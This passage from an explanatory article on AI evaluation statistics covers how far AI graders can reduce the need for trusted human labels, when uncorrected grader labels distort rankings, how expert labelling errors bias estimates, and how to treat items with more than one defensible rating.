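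To illustrate the third part, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader misjudges 10 of them. If the grader's mistakes are accepting all 10 wrong answers, it accepts every answer and provides no information, despite being 90 percent accurate. The most informative grader with 10 mistakes rejects all the wrong answers along with 10 right ones. Even then, half of its rejections are mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 trusted labels combined with the grader give about the same precision as 180 trusted labels alone.

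For the strongest models, expert labeling therefore remains the main cost. Measuring the accuracy of a system that is right 95 percent of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point, takes 1,900 trusted labels without a grader and at least 950 with a grader no more accurate than the system. If the grader makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by up to a factor of 2/ε, rather than 2. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a grader that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system.

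The actual reduction in trusted labels needed was usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama-3-70B as graders on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. With a grader's verdicts added, each trusted label was less useful than two trusted labels alone, except when strong graders judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but each trusted label was still less useful than two alone when Llama-3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the same limit applies to newer graders because it depends only on how accurate the grader is relative to the system it grades.

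Using the grader's labels without correction can completely reverse the ranking of systems. Dorner and colleagues also considered yes-or-no questions on which every system answers correctly wherever the grader does. The systems then differ in accuracy only on questions the grader gets wrong, where correct answers are counted as errors, so more accurate systems score lower.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a grader can then be more accurate than the system. An evaluator can also choose more carefully which answers to check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The stated confidence was inaccurate, but this didn't matter because it only determined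 the groups.

Evaluators can save more labels if they are again willing to make assumptions. *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 to 100 labeled examples with 1,000 unlabeled ones and the probabilities that several classifiers assigned to each class. The method models how those probabilities are distributed within each true class, much as latent class models do for verdicts. On average, its error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labeled examples alone, a reduction that would normally take about 26 times as many labels. It can exceed the limit because it uses several classifiers' scores at once and is not guaranteed to be unbiased. Its estimates will be wrong if the modeled distributions are wrong.

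### When the trusted labels are wrong

Everything above treats the trusted labels as true, but in practice they are usually human judgments. The MMLU-Pro studies used the benchmark's answer key, in which Land and Bikel had found mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labelers agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the experts accept all of those plus 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference converges on 84 percent, because it estimates how often the experts would accept the system's answers. Collecting more expert labels only narrows the interval around 84 percent.

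When experts mistakenly reject right answers, they lower the measured accuracy of the strongest systems most. If a system is right 98 percent of the time and experts reject 3 percent of its right answers, they wrongly reject about 2.9 percent of all its answers, which is more than the 2 percent that are wrong.

Choi and colleagues show in an appendix how to correct for the experts' mistakes when their error rates are known. The experts in the first example accept every right answer and 20 percent of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is (0.84 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 80 percent. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to the experts. It requires no assumptions about the AI grader but, as before, the error rates must hold for this system's answers.

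Measuring the AI grader's own error rates is harder, because calibrating it against fallible experts only measures how well it agrees with them. To estimate its accuracy, Choi and colleagues have to assume that the grader's errors and the experts' errors are conditionally independent, an assumption that trusted labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

It can fail without warning. Suppose that in the same example the AI grader accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and the same 4 wrong answers that the experts accepted, so it accepts 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. The correction formulas, which assume conditional independence, return 100 percent and zero, the rates of a perfect grader. The labels would not reveal the mistake, and an evaluator who used those rates for another system would see no need to correct the grader's verdicts.

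The experts' error rates must also be estimated, usually from a smaller set of answers that a more careful panel has judged. That panel may share some of the experts' misconceptions. The size of its sample also limits the precision of the final estimate, however many answers the experts check.

#### Items with several defensible ratings

Better experts cannot help with an item that has no single right rating. Suppose that of 100 chatbot responses, 30 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 20 could reasonably be called either. Human raters who have to choose one label call 15 of the 20 toxic, and an AI grader calls 5 of them toxic. The humans therefore rate 45 percent of all the responses toxic and the grader rates 35 percent toxic, although neither has made a mistake. Prediction-powered inference would count the 10-point gap as grader error and move the estimate to 45 percent.

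That is the right answer only if the evaluator wants to know which label these raters pick when they must choose one. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask them to mark every label they would accept. The results would show that 30 percent of the responses are toxic on any reasonable reading and 50 percent on at least one such reading. An evaluator who needs a single number has to decide how to count the 20 disputed responses.
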